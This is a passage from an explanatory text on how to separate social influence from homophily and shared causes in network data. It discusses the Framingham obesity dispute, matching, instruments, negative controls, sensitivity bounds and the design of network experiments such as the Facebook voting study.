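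opinion = α + β × (group's average opinion) + γ × (own trait) + δ × (group's average trait).

This is the *linear-in-means model*. Here β measures the effect of other people's opinions and δ the effect of their cycling. Averaging both sides over the whole group and rearranging gives

group's average opinion = [α + (γ + δ) × (group's average trait)] / (1 − β).

So the group's average opinion adds no information beyond its average trait. Substituting this into the first equation shows that we can estimate only the combined weight on the group's trait, (βγ + δ)/(1 − β), from the data. Let γ be 1. The combined weight is then 1 both in a town where people respond to their neighbours' opinions (β = 0.5, δ = 0) and in a town where people ignore those opinions and respond only to how much their neighbours cycle (β = 0, δ = 1). Given suitable values of α, the two towns produce identical data. Manski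 called this the *reflection problem*, because it is like watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to work out which controls the other. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) recounts his conclusion that separating these effects takes very strong assumptions, even in a linear model.

Researchers can avoid this particular problem in most real networks, because not everybody knows everybody. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin showed in 2009 that β and δ can be separated when some people, like Ana and Carla, share a friend but are not friends themselves. If Ana's cycling can affect Carla's opinion only by changing Ben's, then any link between Ana's cycling and Carla's opinion reveals the effect of Ben's opinion. This works only if Ana's cycling is unrelated to anything unrecorded that affects Carla, so it fails if the whole family seeks out outdoor types.

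Shalizi and Thomas showed that hidden traits cause trouble in any network. Their argument, applied to Ana and Ben, uses this diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

*Ana's earlier opinion ← Ana's hidden trait → friendship ← Ben's hidden trait → Ben's later opinion*

The investigator wants to know whether there is also an arrow straight from Ana's earlier opinion to Ben's later one. People's traits are unrelated in the population at large but correlated among friends. In the example above, learning that someone has the trait raises the chance that their friend has it from 50 to 80 per cent. Statisticians call the friendship a *collider*, a common effect of two causes. Looking only at cases where the effect occurred, as every study that compares friends does, creates a link between those causes. Ana's earlier opinion will therefore predict Ben's later one whether or not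 she influenced him.

Adjusting for Ben's own earlier opinion does not remove the link, because his trait can keep changing his opinion. Assuming that all the relationships between the variables are linear does not remove it either. According to Shalizi and Thomas, investigators can separate influence from similarity only if they can measure the traits that affect the behaviour or the traits that affect who befriends whom.

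Influence can also be mistaken for an effect of people's traits. In another of their simulations, people first chose between two options by coin toss, then repeatedly copied a random neighbour. The network had two clusters, one for each type of person. Before long, a person's type predicted their choice, although it had no effect on it. Correcting for type in such data would remove some of the real influence.

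### The dispute over obesity

In their 2007 study of Framingham, Christakis and Fowler mapped clusters of obese people and followed pairs of friends over time. They found that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57 per cent if a friend became obese in the same interval. To rule out other explanations, they compared friendships by who had named whom as a friend. The association was strongest when both had named each other, weaker when only the person had named the friend, and weakest when only the friend had named the person. They reasoned that a shared cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both friends alike, so the difference pointed to influence. They also found no such association between people who only lived near each other.

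Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher replied in 2008 by testing the usual methods on conditions that friends should not be able to pass on. Using data on American adolescents, they found apparent peer effects for acne, headaches and height. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) treats this result as a warning that homophily and shared surroundings may affect such data. The result shows that the usual methods can find contagion where there is none, but it does not show that the effect in Framingham was false.

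The mathematician Russell Lyons, and separately Shalizi and Thomas, criticized the argument from direction because it assumes that similarity is mutual, which it need not be. Suppose instead that Pat names Lee as a friend because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows, while Lee belongs to a support group and names Lou, who has exactly the same injury. Lou's weight will then predict Lee's better than Pat's does, even if none of the three influences another. Lyons showed that similar reasoning could also explain why friends who named each other were the most alike in Framingham. He also objected to the equations because they used each friend's current weight to explain the other's current weight, which can produce contradictory predictions.

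Shalizi and Thomas confirmed the point by simulation. They gave 400 people a hidden trait, made similar people more likely to know each other, and had each person name one friend, favouring people whose trait was near the middle of the range. Only a person's own trait affected how their behaviour changed. In about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, the estimates still differed in the direction that Christakis and Fowler had taken as a sign of influence. They say a very large difference might be hard to produce without influence, but nobody had worked out how large it would have to be.

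In their 2013 review, Christakis and Fowler responded to the criticism by setting out their assumptions and citing other evidence, including experiments, that had different weaknesses from the Framingham data. They accepted that existing methods have limitations that researchers often cannot avoid. Tyler VanderWeele had given them some independent support in 2011, when he calculated how strong hidden similarity would have to be to explain away the findings. He judged the obesity results fairly robust, but found that weak hidden similarity could easily account for those on height, acne and headaches. The criticism of the argument from direction still holds, so the case that obesity is contagious has to rest on other evidence, and the 57 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of the effect's size.

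### Matching people on their histories

The most direct remedy is to compare people who have an adopting friend with people who don't but were equally likely to, judging by their recorded characteristics. Researchers often summarise these characteristics in a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a person with them would have an adopting friend. In 2009, Sinan Aral and colleagues used 46 characteristics to make this comparison for an online service spreading among users of an instant-messaging network. They found that simpler methods had overstated influence by 300 to 700 per cent. But their method still counted as influence any similarity between friends that the 46 characteristics missed.

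In the homophily example, controlling for an imperfect measure of the trait removes only part of the false effect. Suppose a survey correctly classifies 80 per cent of people as having or lacking the trait, with errors unrelated to their friends. Among people classified as having it, 56 per cent of those with a supportive friend support the ban, compared with 44 per cent of the others. Among those classified as lacking it, the figures are 29 and 12 per cent. The true effect is zero, but the apparent effect has only fallen from 21 points to 12 in the first group and 17 in the second.

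*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) tests such adjustments against the result of an experiment in which Facebook randomly withheld some feed stories about friends sharing a link. People who would have seen such a story shared the link 0.130 per cent of the time if Facebook showed it and 0.019 per cent if it did not, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with people who had not seen the story for other reasons, as a researcher without experimental data would have to, and tried to recover the figure of 6.8.

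| What the analysis adjusted for | Estimated effect of exposure | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 times as likely | 320% too high |
| Age and gender | about 22 times | 231% too high |
| Sharing from thousands of other sites, plus general activity | 11.6 times | 71% too high |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same site | 8.9 times | 31% too high |
| All of these | 7.4 times | under 10% too high |

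Matching people on one variable, how often they had already shared links from the same website, reduced error more than matching on thousands of less relevant ones. This is the best evidence that matching can work, but the result depends on a long record of nearly the same behaviour. Eckles and Bakshy warn that matching is harder for rare or new behaviours. For example, there is no six-month record of opinions about a car ban that the council proposed in the spring, so an investigator would have to use related behaviour, such as earlier posts about traffic, and accept a larger error.

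### Borrowing a shock from outside

Another approach is to find an *instrument*, something that changed the peer for reasons unrelated to the focal person. In the Facebook study of emotion by Coviello and colleagues, the instrument was rain in a friend's city. Suppose rain in Ana's city lowers the share of her posts that are upbeat by 2 percentage points, and the share of her friend Ben's by 0.2 points, though his city stays dry. Dividing 0.2 by 2 gives an effect of 0.1 points on Ben for each point of change in Ana.

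*Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (Luo, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for using instruments to estimate peer effects in pairs such as couples. Each person's instrument must change that person's behaviour, must be unrelated to hidden traits, must not directly change the partner's behaviour, and must affect the outcome only through the person's own behaviour. A study of retirement might use the age at which each partner qualifies for a pension as the instrument. If couples plan their retirement together, one partner reaching that age may directly lead the other to retire, which breaks the third condition.

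A small violation biases the estimate more when the instrument is weak. If the rain also lowers Ben's upbeat posts by 0.1 points directly, because it cancels a match he wanted to watch, this adds a false 0.05 to the estimated effect, which is half of the total. If the rain had changed Ana's upbeat posts by only 0.2 points, the same direct effect on Ben would have added 0.5.

Some researchers have proposed using genes as instruments for obesity, since a friend's genes should affect a person's weight only through the friend's weight. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* reports that these genes usually have weak effects on weight, so analyses using them had little power to detect contagion. A gene would also fail as an instrument if it affected other traits by which people choose their friends.

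For an AI system, an outage or a change to the ranking in one region might serve this purpose. Carla would be a good person to study during an outage because she has no account, so it cannot affect her directly. But the outage may affect all her friends at once, so the study would measure their combined effect on her, not Ben's alone.

### Using outcomes that cannot spread

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher used height as a *negative control*, which is an outcome that peers cannot affect or an exposure that cannot affect the focal person. Any apparent effect must then come from bias. Men are more likely to die after their wives die, but this could be only because unhealthy people marry each other. To test this, Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis also looked at ex-wives in a 2008 study, since the men had chosen them in much the same way but their deaths should affect the men less. They found a strong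 association for current wives and no significant one for ex-wives.

Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen go further and use two negative controls to correct the bias. In their example, the controls are the focal person's headaches, which a peer's behaviour should not cause, and the peer's headaches, which should not affect the focal person.

In the simplest, linear case, the correction works as follows. Suppose a regression includes both whether a person's friend supports the ban and whether the friend has frequent headaches. People whose friend has headaches are 2 percentage points more likely to have headaches themselves and 4 points more likely to support the ban. The friend's headaches caused neither, so both figures reflect hidden similarity, which evidently matters twice as much for support as for headaches. People whose friend supports the ban are 5 points more likely to have headaches and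 14 points more likely to support the ban themselves. The friend's opinion cannot cause headaches, so those 5 points also reflect hidden similarity. They correspond to 10 points of support, which leaves 4 points for influence.

The method can deal with homophily and shared surroundings together, but it depends on well-chosen controls. The hidden traits that affect the opinion must also be related to headaches. If a fondness for cycling increases support for the ban but has nothing to do with headaches, the controls carry no information about it. The method also assumes that headaches don't spread between friends, but they can if friends give each other colds.

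### Reading hidden traits from the network

If similar people befriend each other, the pattern of friendships contains information about their traits. With enough friendships per person, the network in the homophily example would divide into two visible clusters, and comparing people within a cluster would remove most of the false effect. Edward McFowland and Cosma Shalizi proved that a version of this method works for linear effects, provided that people either belong to blocks that determine their chance of a tie or occupy positions in a hidden space and befriend those nearby.

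The guarantee depends on that condition. Shalizi and Thomas warned that sorting people into the wrong kind of groups could make the bias worse. Researchers can also infer from the network only the traits that shaped friendships. If the closure of a bus route changed how the residents of one street felt about cars, their earlier friendships would not show it.

*Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (Liu, 2026) uses estimated positions of this kind to study a text-message service for contacting officials in 16 Ugandan villages. Of 3,018 residents, 135 had adopted it. Village leaders had nearly twice as many ties as other people, so they were more likely to know an adopter. They were probably also more active in politics anyway. Liu's method adjusts for such differences, but it estimates the effect of friends' adoption by any path and is not designed to isolate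 contagion. Liu also argues for using estimated positions in large groups but does not prove the argument.

### Settling for a limit

Investigators may be able to show that an effect is not zero even if they cannot measure its size. *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2013) presents a way to do this using the timing of changes.

Suppose four monthly surveys ask Ana and Ben whether they support the ban. Ben might answer "no, yes, no, no" or "no, no, yes, no". Both sequences start with "no" and contain the same month-to-month steps in a different order. If his answers depend only on his previous answer and on fixed traits, the two sequences are equally likely, whatever those traits are and whatever Ana said. Now take many pairs of friends in which the first friend's only "yes" came in month two and the second friend gave one of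 these two sequences. The second friend's "yes" should come in month three about as often as in month two. If it comes in month three more often, fixed similarity cannot be the reason. Ver Steeg and Galstyan used many such comparisons to calculate a lower limit on the strength of influence.

Their test passed two trials on data from Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, finding no influence in the one with only homophily and detecting the copying in the other. In a preliminary analysis of four waves of the Framingham data, they coded whether each person's body mass index had risen by more than the median since the last survey. With 99 per cent confidence, they could reject the hypothesis that there was no influence.

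That result supports Christakis and Fowler, but the test assumes that nothing outside the pair affects both people's timing. For smoking, the data did not fit even a model with both homophily and unlimited influence, perhaps because new laws made many people quit at once. The weight data showed no such sign of an outside cause, though the test could have missed a weaker one.

Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, asks instead how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain an association away. The calculation uses the factor

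B(a, b) = (a × b) / (a + b − 1),

where *a* is how many times likelier the outcome is for one hidden type than another, and *b* is how unevenly the types are spread. The investigator works out one factor for people with an adopting friend and another for people without, then divides the observed ratio by both. If the result is above 1, a trait of that strength cannot be the whole explanation.

In the homophily example, the observed ratio is 46 to 26, or about 1.80. The trait makes support 12 times as likely (60 per cent against 5), so *a* = 12. People with the trait are half of the group but 75 per cent of those with a supportive friend, so *b* = 1.51 and the factor is 1.45. They are 38 per cent of those without one, which gives *b* = 1.32 and a factor of 1.29. Dividing 1.80 by both factors gives 0.97. The bound correctly gives no evidence of influence, but we could calculate it only because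 we knew how strong the trait was.

Clark applies the method to the American bank rescue of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the rescue by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September and passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members had switched from no to yes. To test whether they followed colleagues, Clark linked members who had sponsored the same bills, leaving out bills with ten or more cosponsors. Among members who first voted no, the share who switched to yes, adjusted for both members' parties, was 27.3 per cent for those linked to a colleague who had voted yes and 23.7 per cent for those linked to a colleague who had voted no. The ratio is 1.155, with a lower 95 per cent confidence limit of 1.039.

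Clark used party as a yardstick for how much a hidden trait could affect the result. A trait a quarter as strong as party would leave the lower limit at 1.018, still above 1, but a trait half as strong would bring it down to 0.971. So the evidence that votes spread holds only if ideology, pressure from constituents and everything else unrecorded matter much less than party does. Even this is only a demonstration, because Clark measured the strength of party from the same votes, which the formal method does not allow. The bounds also assume that hidden traits stay fixed, so they would not account for a lobbying campaign that reached linked members between the two votes.

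### When a sound method still gives no answer

An effect is *identified* if unlimited data of the right kind would reveal it, but a real dataset may not. *Peer effects in the linear-in-means model may be inestimable even when identified* (Hayes and Levin, 2024) shows how this happens.

Suppose a coin toss decides who sees a campaign, and an investigator compares people by the share of their friends who saw it. That share typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points if each person has 10 friends, but by less than 2 points if each has 1,000. With 1,000 friends, everyone has almost the same exposure, so its effect is hard to separate from the average outcome they all share. Hayes and Levin prove that the same problem arises with friends' average outcomes. In their simulations, the networks met the usual conditions for separating peer effects, yet the error in the main estimates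 did not shrink as the networks grew.

The problem arises when the trait or treatment is unrelated to the network and even the least connected people gain friends as the network grows. It eases when traits cluster among friends, because exposure then varies more, but clustered traits are also the most likely to come with hidden similarity. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) reports a related weakness in methods that use friends of friends. When most people know each other, or everyone has a similar position in the network, friends of friends add little information beyond what friends already provide.

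The list of friends may be wrong, because people forget contacts and name different friends depending on how the question is worded. Hayes and Levin (2026), in *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing*, replace the recorded ties with estimates of how likely each pair of people is to be connected, based on the pattern of the whole network. This can correct for random errors, but they do not expect it to work when a survey limits how many friends people may name.

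Even a correct estimate can look more certain than it is, because friends tend to give similar answers. If 1,000 people form 200 groups of five, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.25, their answers estimate an average only as precisely as those of 500 unrelated people would. An analysis that ignores this correlation will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, whether or not anyone influenced anyone else.

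### When the recommender is the shared cause

Recommender systems learn from what people and their contacts have clicked on, so they tend to show friends similar material. This adds a difficulty that the Framingham study did not have. If the feed shows both Ana and Ben posts in favour of the car ban, both may come to support it without talking to each other.

The homophily example also fits this case if the trait is having seen the campaign in one's feed, and 80 per cent of friendships join two people who both saw it or both did not. People with a supportive friend again support the ban 46 per cent of the time, and the others 26 per cent. This looks like contagion, but all of the system's influence is direct. An investigator who mistook it for contagion would expect correcting Ana's feed to help Ben, when it is Ben's own feed that needs correcting.

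This shared cause is harder to deal with than a fixed trait, because a feed can change from week to week. Ver Steeg and Galstyan's test and Clark's bounds both assume that hidden causes stay constant. A recommender can also make people change one after another, as they would under contagion. If it shows a post to Ana, registers her click and then shows the post to Ben, he will change after she does. Her click contributes through the route in which a system learns from some people and predicts for others, but a stranger's click could have had the same effect.

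Matching on past behaviour should help, since the recommender uses much the same records. Eckles and Bakshy note that their fullest model resembles methods used for product recommendation. Logs of what each person saw would help more, because the investigator could compare people whose feeds showed the same things. Without logs, the investigator can borrow the idea behind the test on ex-wives and look for people with tastes like Ben's but no tie to Ana. If they changed as much as he did at the same time, the feed is a likelier explanation than anything Ana said.

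Carla has no account, so the feed cannot have changed her directly, but her upbringing with Ben and the newspaper they both read remain possible explanations. None of the studies described here measures how much of an apparent peer effect comes from a recommender.

### Choosing a method

1. Check that the peer changed before the focal person did, and list everything else that could have reached both of them, including the service's own recommendations.
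2. Run the planned analysis on something that cannot spread, such as height, and on similar people who have no tie. If it finds an effect there, do not trust it on the real question without a correction.
3. Look for an event that changed the peer strongly and had no other way to reach the focal person. If there is one, use it as an instrument.
4. If not, and the records cover many earlier instances of nearly the same behaviour, match people on those. For a new behaviour, expect much of the bias to remain.
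5. If the important traits are unrecorded, look for a pair of negative controls that the same traits affect. Failing that, use the timing test if each pair has at least four yes-or-no observations, or sensitivity bounds if there are only two.
6. Before looking at the result, simulate data with a known effect on the actual network. If the method cannot recover that effect, collect different data or, where possible, randomise.

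## Designing an experiment that captures effects on untreated people

Random assignment is unrelated to people's tastes, upbringing or choice of newspaper, so experiments that use it avoid the hidden similarity that biases observational studies. Online services run such experiments constantly, usually by giving a new feature to a random half of their users and comparing them with the other half. This works well for a change such as a larger font, but badly for anything that people pass on to their friends, because it can also affect friends in the other half.

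### What an ordinary test leaves out

Suppose a new feature raises a user's support for the car ban by 2 points on a 100-point scale. It also raises support by 3 points times the share of that user's friends who have the feature, because the friends talk about what they see. If everyone gets the feature, support rises by 2 + 3 = 5 points.

Now the service tries the feature on a random half of its users. About half of each person's friends have it, whichever group that person is in. Users with the feature gain 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 points and users without it gain 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The difference is 2, because the influence between friends adds 1.5 points to both groups and cancels out. Testing ten million users instead of ten thousand would make the estimate more precise, but it would still leave out that influence.

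That figure is a correct estimate of the direct influence. But the second group is not a valid baseline for outcomes without the feature, because its members have already gained 1.5 points from their friends.

The service could instead give the feature to whole clusters of friends. Suppose it treats half the clusters, and 80 per cent of each person's friendships lie within their own cluster. Someone in a treated cluster has the feature, and so do 90 per cent of their friends (all of the 80 per cent inside the cluster and half of the 20 per cent outside). They gain 2 + 3 × 0.9 = 4.7 points. Someone in an untreated cluster gains 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points, because 10 per cent of their friends have the feature, so the difference is 4.4 points.

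| Comparison | Treated people's friends who have the feature | Untreated people's friends who have it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of users | 50% | 50% | 2 points |
| Random half of clusters | 90% | 10% | 4.4 points |
| Full launch against no launch | 100% | 0% | 5 points |

### Interference, exposure and three kinds of effect

Y(own; others) is a person's outcome given their own treatment (1 if treated, 0 if not) and everyone else's. Interference means that at least one person's outcome changes when other people's treatments change and their own stays the same.

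There are too many combinations of treatments to estimate separately, so researchers choose an *exposure mapping*, a rule for which other people's treatments affect a person, and how. In the example above, the rule was the share of friends who have the feature. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler rule based only on whether a person is treated and whether at least one friend is. If the service treats only Ana, Ben counts as untreated with a treated friend, and Carla as untreated with no treated friend.

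The rule thus assumes that Carla is unaffected, but whether she is affected is what the investigator wants to find out. In the three-person calculation without the prediction loop, the feed moved Ben by 0.067 and Carla by 0.033. An analysis that used Carla as the baseline would estimate the effect on Ben as 0.033, half the true figure, and the effect on Carla as zero. *Causal Inference in Connected Populations with Contagion* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) describes the same problem in larger networks, where unrestricted contagion carries effects past immediate neighbours and so violates any rule that assumes they stop there.

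A rule can also count the right people but miss important differences between them. In *Peer Effects in Signed Networks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) count treated friends and treated antagonists separately. Suppose Ben has three friends and one rival in the cycling club. If treating a friend raises his support for the ban by 1 point and treating the rival lowers it by 3, the average effect of treating one of the four is zero, even though all of them influence him. Estimating the effects separately needs a lot of data, however. When Du and colleagues reanalysed a school experiment this way, none of their estimates was clearly different from zero after they corrected for testing several effects.

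Once there is a rule, three effects can be defined:

direct effect = Y(1; others) − Y(0; others)

indirect effect = Y(0; all others treated) − Y(0; no others treated)

total effect = Y(1; all others treated) − Y(0; no others treated)

The direct effect is the change in a person's outcome when only their own treatment changes. The indirect effect is the change in an untreated person's outcome when everyone else is treated. The total effect is the difference in outcomes between treating everyone and treating nobody. In the example, these effects are 2, 3 and 5 points, respectively.

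The direct effect of a treatment may depend on how many other people have it, just as a fax machine is more useful when more people own one. A report of a direct effect should therefore state how many other people had the treatment at the time.

Contagion complicates the direct effect in another way, as Bhadra and Schweinberger show with households of two. Suppose a feature lifts Ana's mood by 2 points, and she and her partner each pass on half of any change in their own mood. His mood rises by 1 point, which lifts hers by another 0.5, and so on until hers is up 2.67 points and his is up 1.33. His treatment is held fixed but his mood still changes, so a quarter of the effect on Ana comes back to her through him. This feedback becomes negligible when people have many ties that each matter little.

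### Varying coverage between groups

*Two-stage randomisation* first assigns each group a share of members to treat, then picks those members at random. Suppose some isolated towns get the feature for 20 per cent of their residents and others for 80 per cent, and untreated people gain 0.6 points in the first set of towns and 2.4 in the second. These people don't have the feature themselves, so the 1.8-point difference must come from other people. Comparing treated and untreated people within a town also gives the direct effect, which is 2 points in every town.

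*Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) uses the same two percentages to illustrate a version of the design for behaviour that researchers can encourage but not impose. The Honduran health trial was a larger experiment of this kind, with eight levels of coverage.

Interference can make a comparison within groups overstate a benefit, not only understate it, as a cash-transfer programme in Kenya shows. Haushofer and Shapiro chose villages at random and gave about $400 to a random half of the households in them. Aronow and colleagues recount that three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month, their neighbours who got nothing $188, and households in villages outside the programme $217. A comparison within the villages would have shown a gain of $47 a month. Compared with households in the other villages, recipients were only $18 better off,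 and their neighbours were $29 worse off.

The Kenyan trial used only one level of coverage, so it cannot show what would happen if every household got the money. Adding levels helps, but each level needs its own groups, and the groups must have little contact with each other. Villages and schools may be separate enough for this, but the users of a large online service are not.

### Treating clusters of a network

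When a network has no natural divisions, software can split it into clusters with many ties inside them and as few as possible between them. The service then randomly chooses which clusters get the feature, which makes it more likely that a person and all their friends have it. If the service instead chose half of all users individually, the chance that someone's ten friends all had the feature would be about one in a thousand, so the data would contain almost nobody in the situation everyone would be in after a full launch.

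Some friendships always cross between clusters, though. Taylor and Eckles (2017) report in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* that even dividing Facebook into only 1,000 clusters leaves more than 40 per cent of friendships between clusters. At that rate, the cluster test in the example would give less than 2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 points.

Using larger clusters separates fewer friends but leaves fewer clusters to randomize. Precision also falls when people in the same cluster give similar answers. If the correlation between their answers is 0.01, a million people in 1,000 equal clusters give about as much precision as 91,000 people randomized individually.

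A cluster test also doesn't show how much of the effect passed between friends, because nearly everyone who has the feature also has friends with it. A result of 4.4 points could be entirely direct. Running an individual test alongside helps to separate the direct and indirect effects. If the individual test gives 2 points, the remaining 2.4 came from a difference of 80 percentage points in friends' coverage. That implies an indirect effect of 3 points at full coverage if the effect rises in proportion to coverage, which it may not do in a complex contagion.

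### Encouraging a person's peers

Another approach is to nudge the peers and measure the focal person. Nickerson's 2008 study of voting, which Aronow and colleagues describe, did this with households of two registered voters. Canvassers urged whoever came to the door to vote or, in other households, to recycle. Nickerson then compared the voters who had *not* come to the door. The recycling appeal made the comparison fair because it let him compare only households where someone had answered, which may differ from households where nobody does. The appeal to vote also affected the other person, but that does not prove that one person's decision to vote changed the other's, because the first might just have repeated the canvasser's message.

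To attribute an effect to the peer's behaviour, researchers use the encouragement as an instrument. The encouragement must affect the focal person only through that behaviour (the *exclusion restriction*). The analysis of the mobile-coupon campaign relied on this assumption, as did *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs* (Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy, 2016), which studied how comments and likes from friends affect people on Facebook.

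For three weeks in 2012, Facebook randomly varied how people's posts looked in their friends' feeds. Some people's friends saw an open comment box, while other people's friends had to click to open one. Facebook also varied whether friends saw earlier comments in full or only a count. The study covered 48.9 million focal users, whose posts could reach about 905 million others. All of a focal user's friends saw that user's posts in the same format, but they might see another user's posts in a different one. Focal users never saw how their own posts looked to others, so the format plausibly affected them only through the comments they received, as the exclusion restriction requires.

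The formats increased the feedback people received by 0.2 to 1.3 per cent. From these small differences, Eckles and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent more feedback would lead people to give others 1.1 per cent more likes and 1.1 per cent more comments, and to write 0.7 per cent more posts. So a change to Ben's screen affected how much Ana posted and how much feedback she gave others. But the 10 per cent is an extrapolation. At the largest increase Facebook produced, 1.3 per cent, the number of posts would have risen by only about 0.09 per cent.

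Eckles and colleagues also ran an observational analysis, comparing similar people who happened to get more or less feedback. Its estimates were about four to six times as large as the experiment's for posting and for feedback to others, but 36 to 68 per cent too small for replies to comments on a person's own posts. Investigators therefore can't assume that an observational estimate is an upper limit on the effect.

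The experiment had some interference, because focal users who got more comments also gave more to friends who were focal users. Eckles and colleagues repeated their test for posting while allowing for substantial interference of this kind, and the result remained statistically significant.

### Randomising what passes along a tie

Researchers can also leave the peer's behaviour unchanged and randomise whether other people learn about it. Taylor and Eckles describe an experiment in which Aral and Walker built a Facebook application that sent notifications to a random selection of each user's friends. In another, Facebook showed users advertisements for pages their friends had already liked, and varied whether the friends' names appeared in the advertisement. The friends had liked the page whether or not their names were shown, so any difference in clicks came from the names.

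This is the most precise way to study a single channel, and it suits the question of whether a ranking algorithm should pass on a friend's post. But it measures only that channel, so if Facebook hides Ana's post about the car ban from Ben and she tells him about it anyway, the experiment will understate her influence on him.

Treating each tie separately is also expensive, because the service may have to rebuild both its experiment software and its product, according to *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals* (2019). Some versions are not feasible because users would not accept a company delaying or intercepting their real messages. The paper instead uses variation that already occurs in the queue of notifications to a person's contacts.

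### Weighting and testing the results

Even when a coin toss decides who is treated, people with many friends are more likely to have a treated friend, and they may also differ in other ways.

Suppose 80 people have one friend each and rate the car ban at 4 out of 10 on average. Another 80 have three friends each and rate it at 6. Nobody influences anybody. If the service treats half of all users at random, about 40 of the first group and 70 of the second will have at least one treated friend. The average rating is 5.3 among people with a treated friend and 4.4 among the rest. This gap of 0.9 arises only because people with more friends rate the ban higher and are also more likely to have a treated friend, but it could be mistaken for influence.

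Aronow and Samii (2017) correct this by weighting each person by one divided by the probability of the exposure they ended up with. People with one friend had a probability of 1/2 either way, so each counts twice. Among people with three friends, those with at least one treated friend had a probability of 7/8 and count 8/7 times, while those with none had a probability of 1/8 and count eight times. Both weighted averages are 5, so the false effect disappears. The researchers know how they assigned the treatment, so they can calculate these probabilities exactly or estimate them by repeating the assignment many times on a computer. Propensity scores in an observational study have to be inferred from how people behaved.

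The method depends on an accurate exposure mapping, and large weights make its estimates unstable. If each person independently has a 50% chance of being treated, someone with ten friends has a 1 in 1,024 chance that none of them is treated. When that happens, the person's answer gets a weight of 1,024, so one unusual answer can greatly change the result. People with no friends can never have a treated friend, so the comparison has to leave them out.

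A *randomisation test* checks whether people influence each other at all. The researchers pick a set of focal people and keep their treatment unchanged. They then redraw everyone else's treatment 1,000 times on a computer, using the real experiment's procedure. Each time, they calculate how closely the focal people's actual outcomes follow their friends' redrawn treatments. If other people's treatment makes no difference, the real assignment should look like one more random draw. If it gives a stronger link than 990 of the 1,000 redraws, chance is an unlikely explanation.

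This test requires no assumption about the size of the direct effect or whether it varies between people. However, it does not measure the size of the influence, which requires a model of how exposure affects people.

### Sample size, friend lists and dinner tables

Effects on peers are usually smaller than effects on the people treated, and the sample an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. In the three-person calculation, Carla moved one-seventh as far as Ana, so detecting her shift would take 49 times as many people. Weak encouragement increases the required sample further. If a nudge changes only one peer in ten, the average effect on focal people is a tenth of what it would be if every peer changed, and the experiment needs 100 times as many people.

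Randomising does not correct a wrong list of friends. Taylor and Eckles note that most people have online "friends" they never meet and real friends they have never added, and that a ranked feed may not show one friend's posts to another. Suppose ten friends influence each person, and the service lists ten friends for each person but only six of them are among those ten. In an experiment that treats individuals at random, an analysis based on the list would put the indirect effect in the running example at 1.8 points instead of 3. Logs of who saw whose posts improve the list for online influence. For influence at home, asking people whom they talk to works better.

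Researchers should list people's ties before the experiment starts, because the treatment may change them. If a new feed leads treated people such as Ana to befriend campaigners, a list made at the end will show that they have more friends who campaign, and an investigator may mistake this effect of the treatment for a cause. An early list also lets researchers study new ties as an outcome.

To detect an effect on Carla, the experiment also has to measure something outside the service. It could ask each user to name a sibling or close friend before randomly assigning feeds, then survey those people at the end without telling them which feed the user had. Public records can replace the survey, but they cover few of the things people might influence each other to do. Many American states keep public records of who voted, which made possible the best-known experiment on influence through a social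 network.

### The 61-million-person voting message

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million adult Facebook users saw a message at the top of their feed that urged them to vote, linked to polling places, and offered an "I Voted" button. It also showed photographs of up to six friends who had pressed the button. About 611,000 others saw the message without the photographs, and 613,000 saw no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

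Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with photographs than among people who saw nothing. The message without photographs made no difference. Each close friend who received the message with photographs raised a person's turnout by another 0.224 points, while other Facebook friends had no detectable effect. Close friendships were the fifth with the most interaction on the site, about ten per person. Bond and colleagues conclude that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and 280,000 through their friends.

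The second figure is much less certain than the first. To test whether the friend effect could be due to chance, Bond and colleagues reshuffled everyone's treatment, including the focal person's own. Taylor and Eckles object that this assumes the message had no direct effect, when Bond and colleagues had already shown that it did. Such tests too often detect spillovers that don't exist, and the estimate of 0.224 was not far above 0.174, the top of the range that the reshuffling attributed to chance.

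The total also depends on an extrapolation. Because 98 per cent of users got the full message, about four in five people with ten close friends had all ten get it. The data therefore mostly show the difference between people whose close friends all got the message and people who had one friend left out. Multiplying that difference by the number of close friends assumes that the first friend to get the message has as much effect as the last.

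Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) explain in *Social influence and political mobilization* that the design left another question open. Everyone who saw the message in 2010 could also see stories in their feed about friends who had pressed the button. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of Facebook's own encouragement from the effect of seeing what friends had done.

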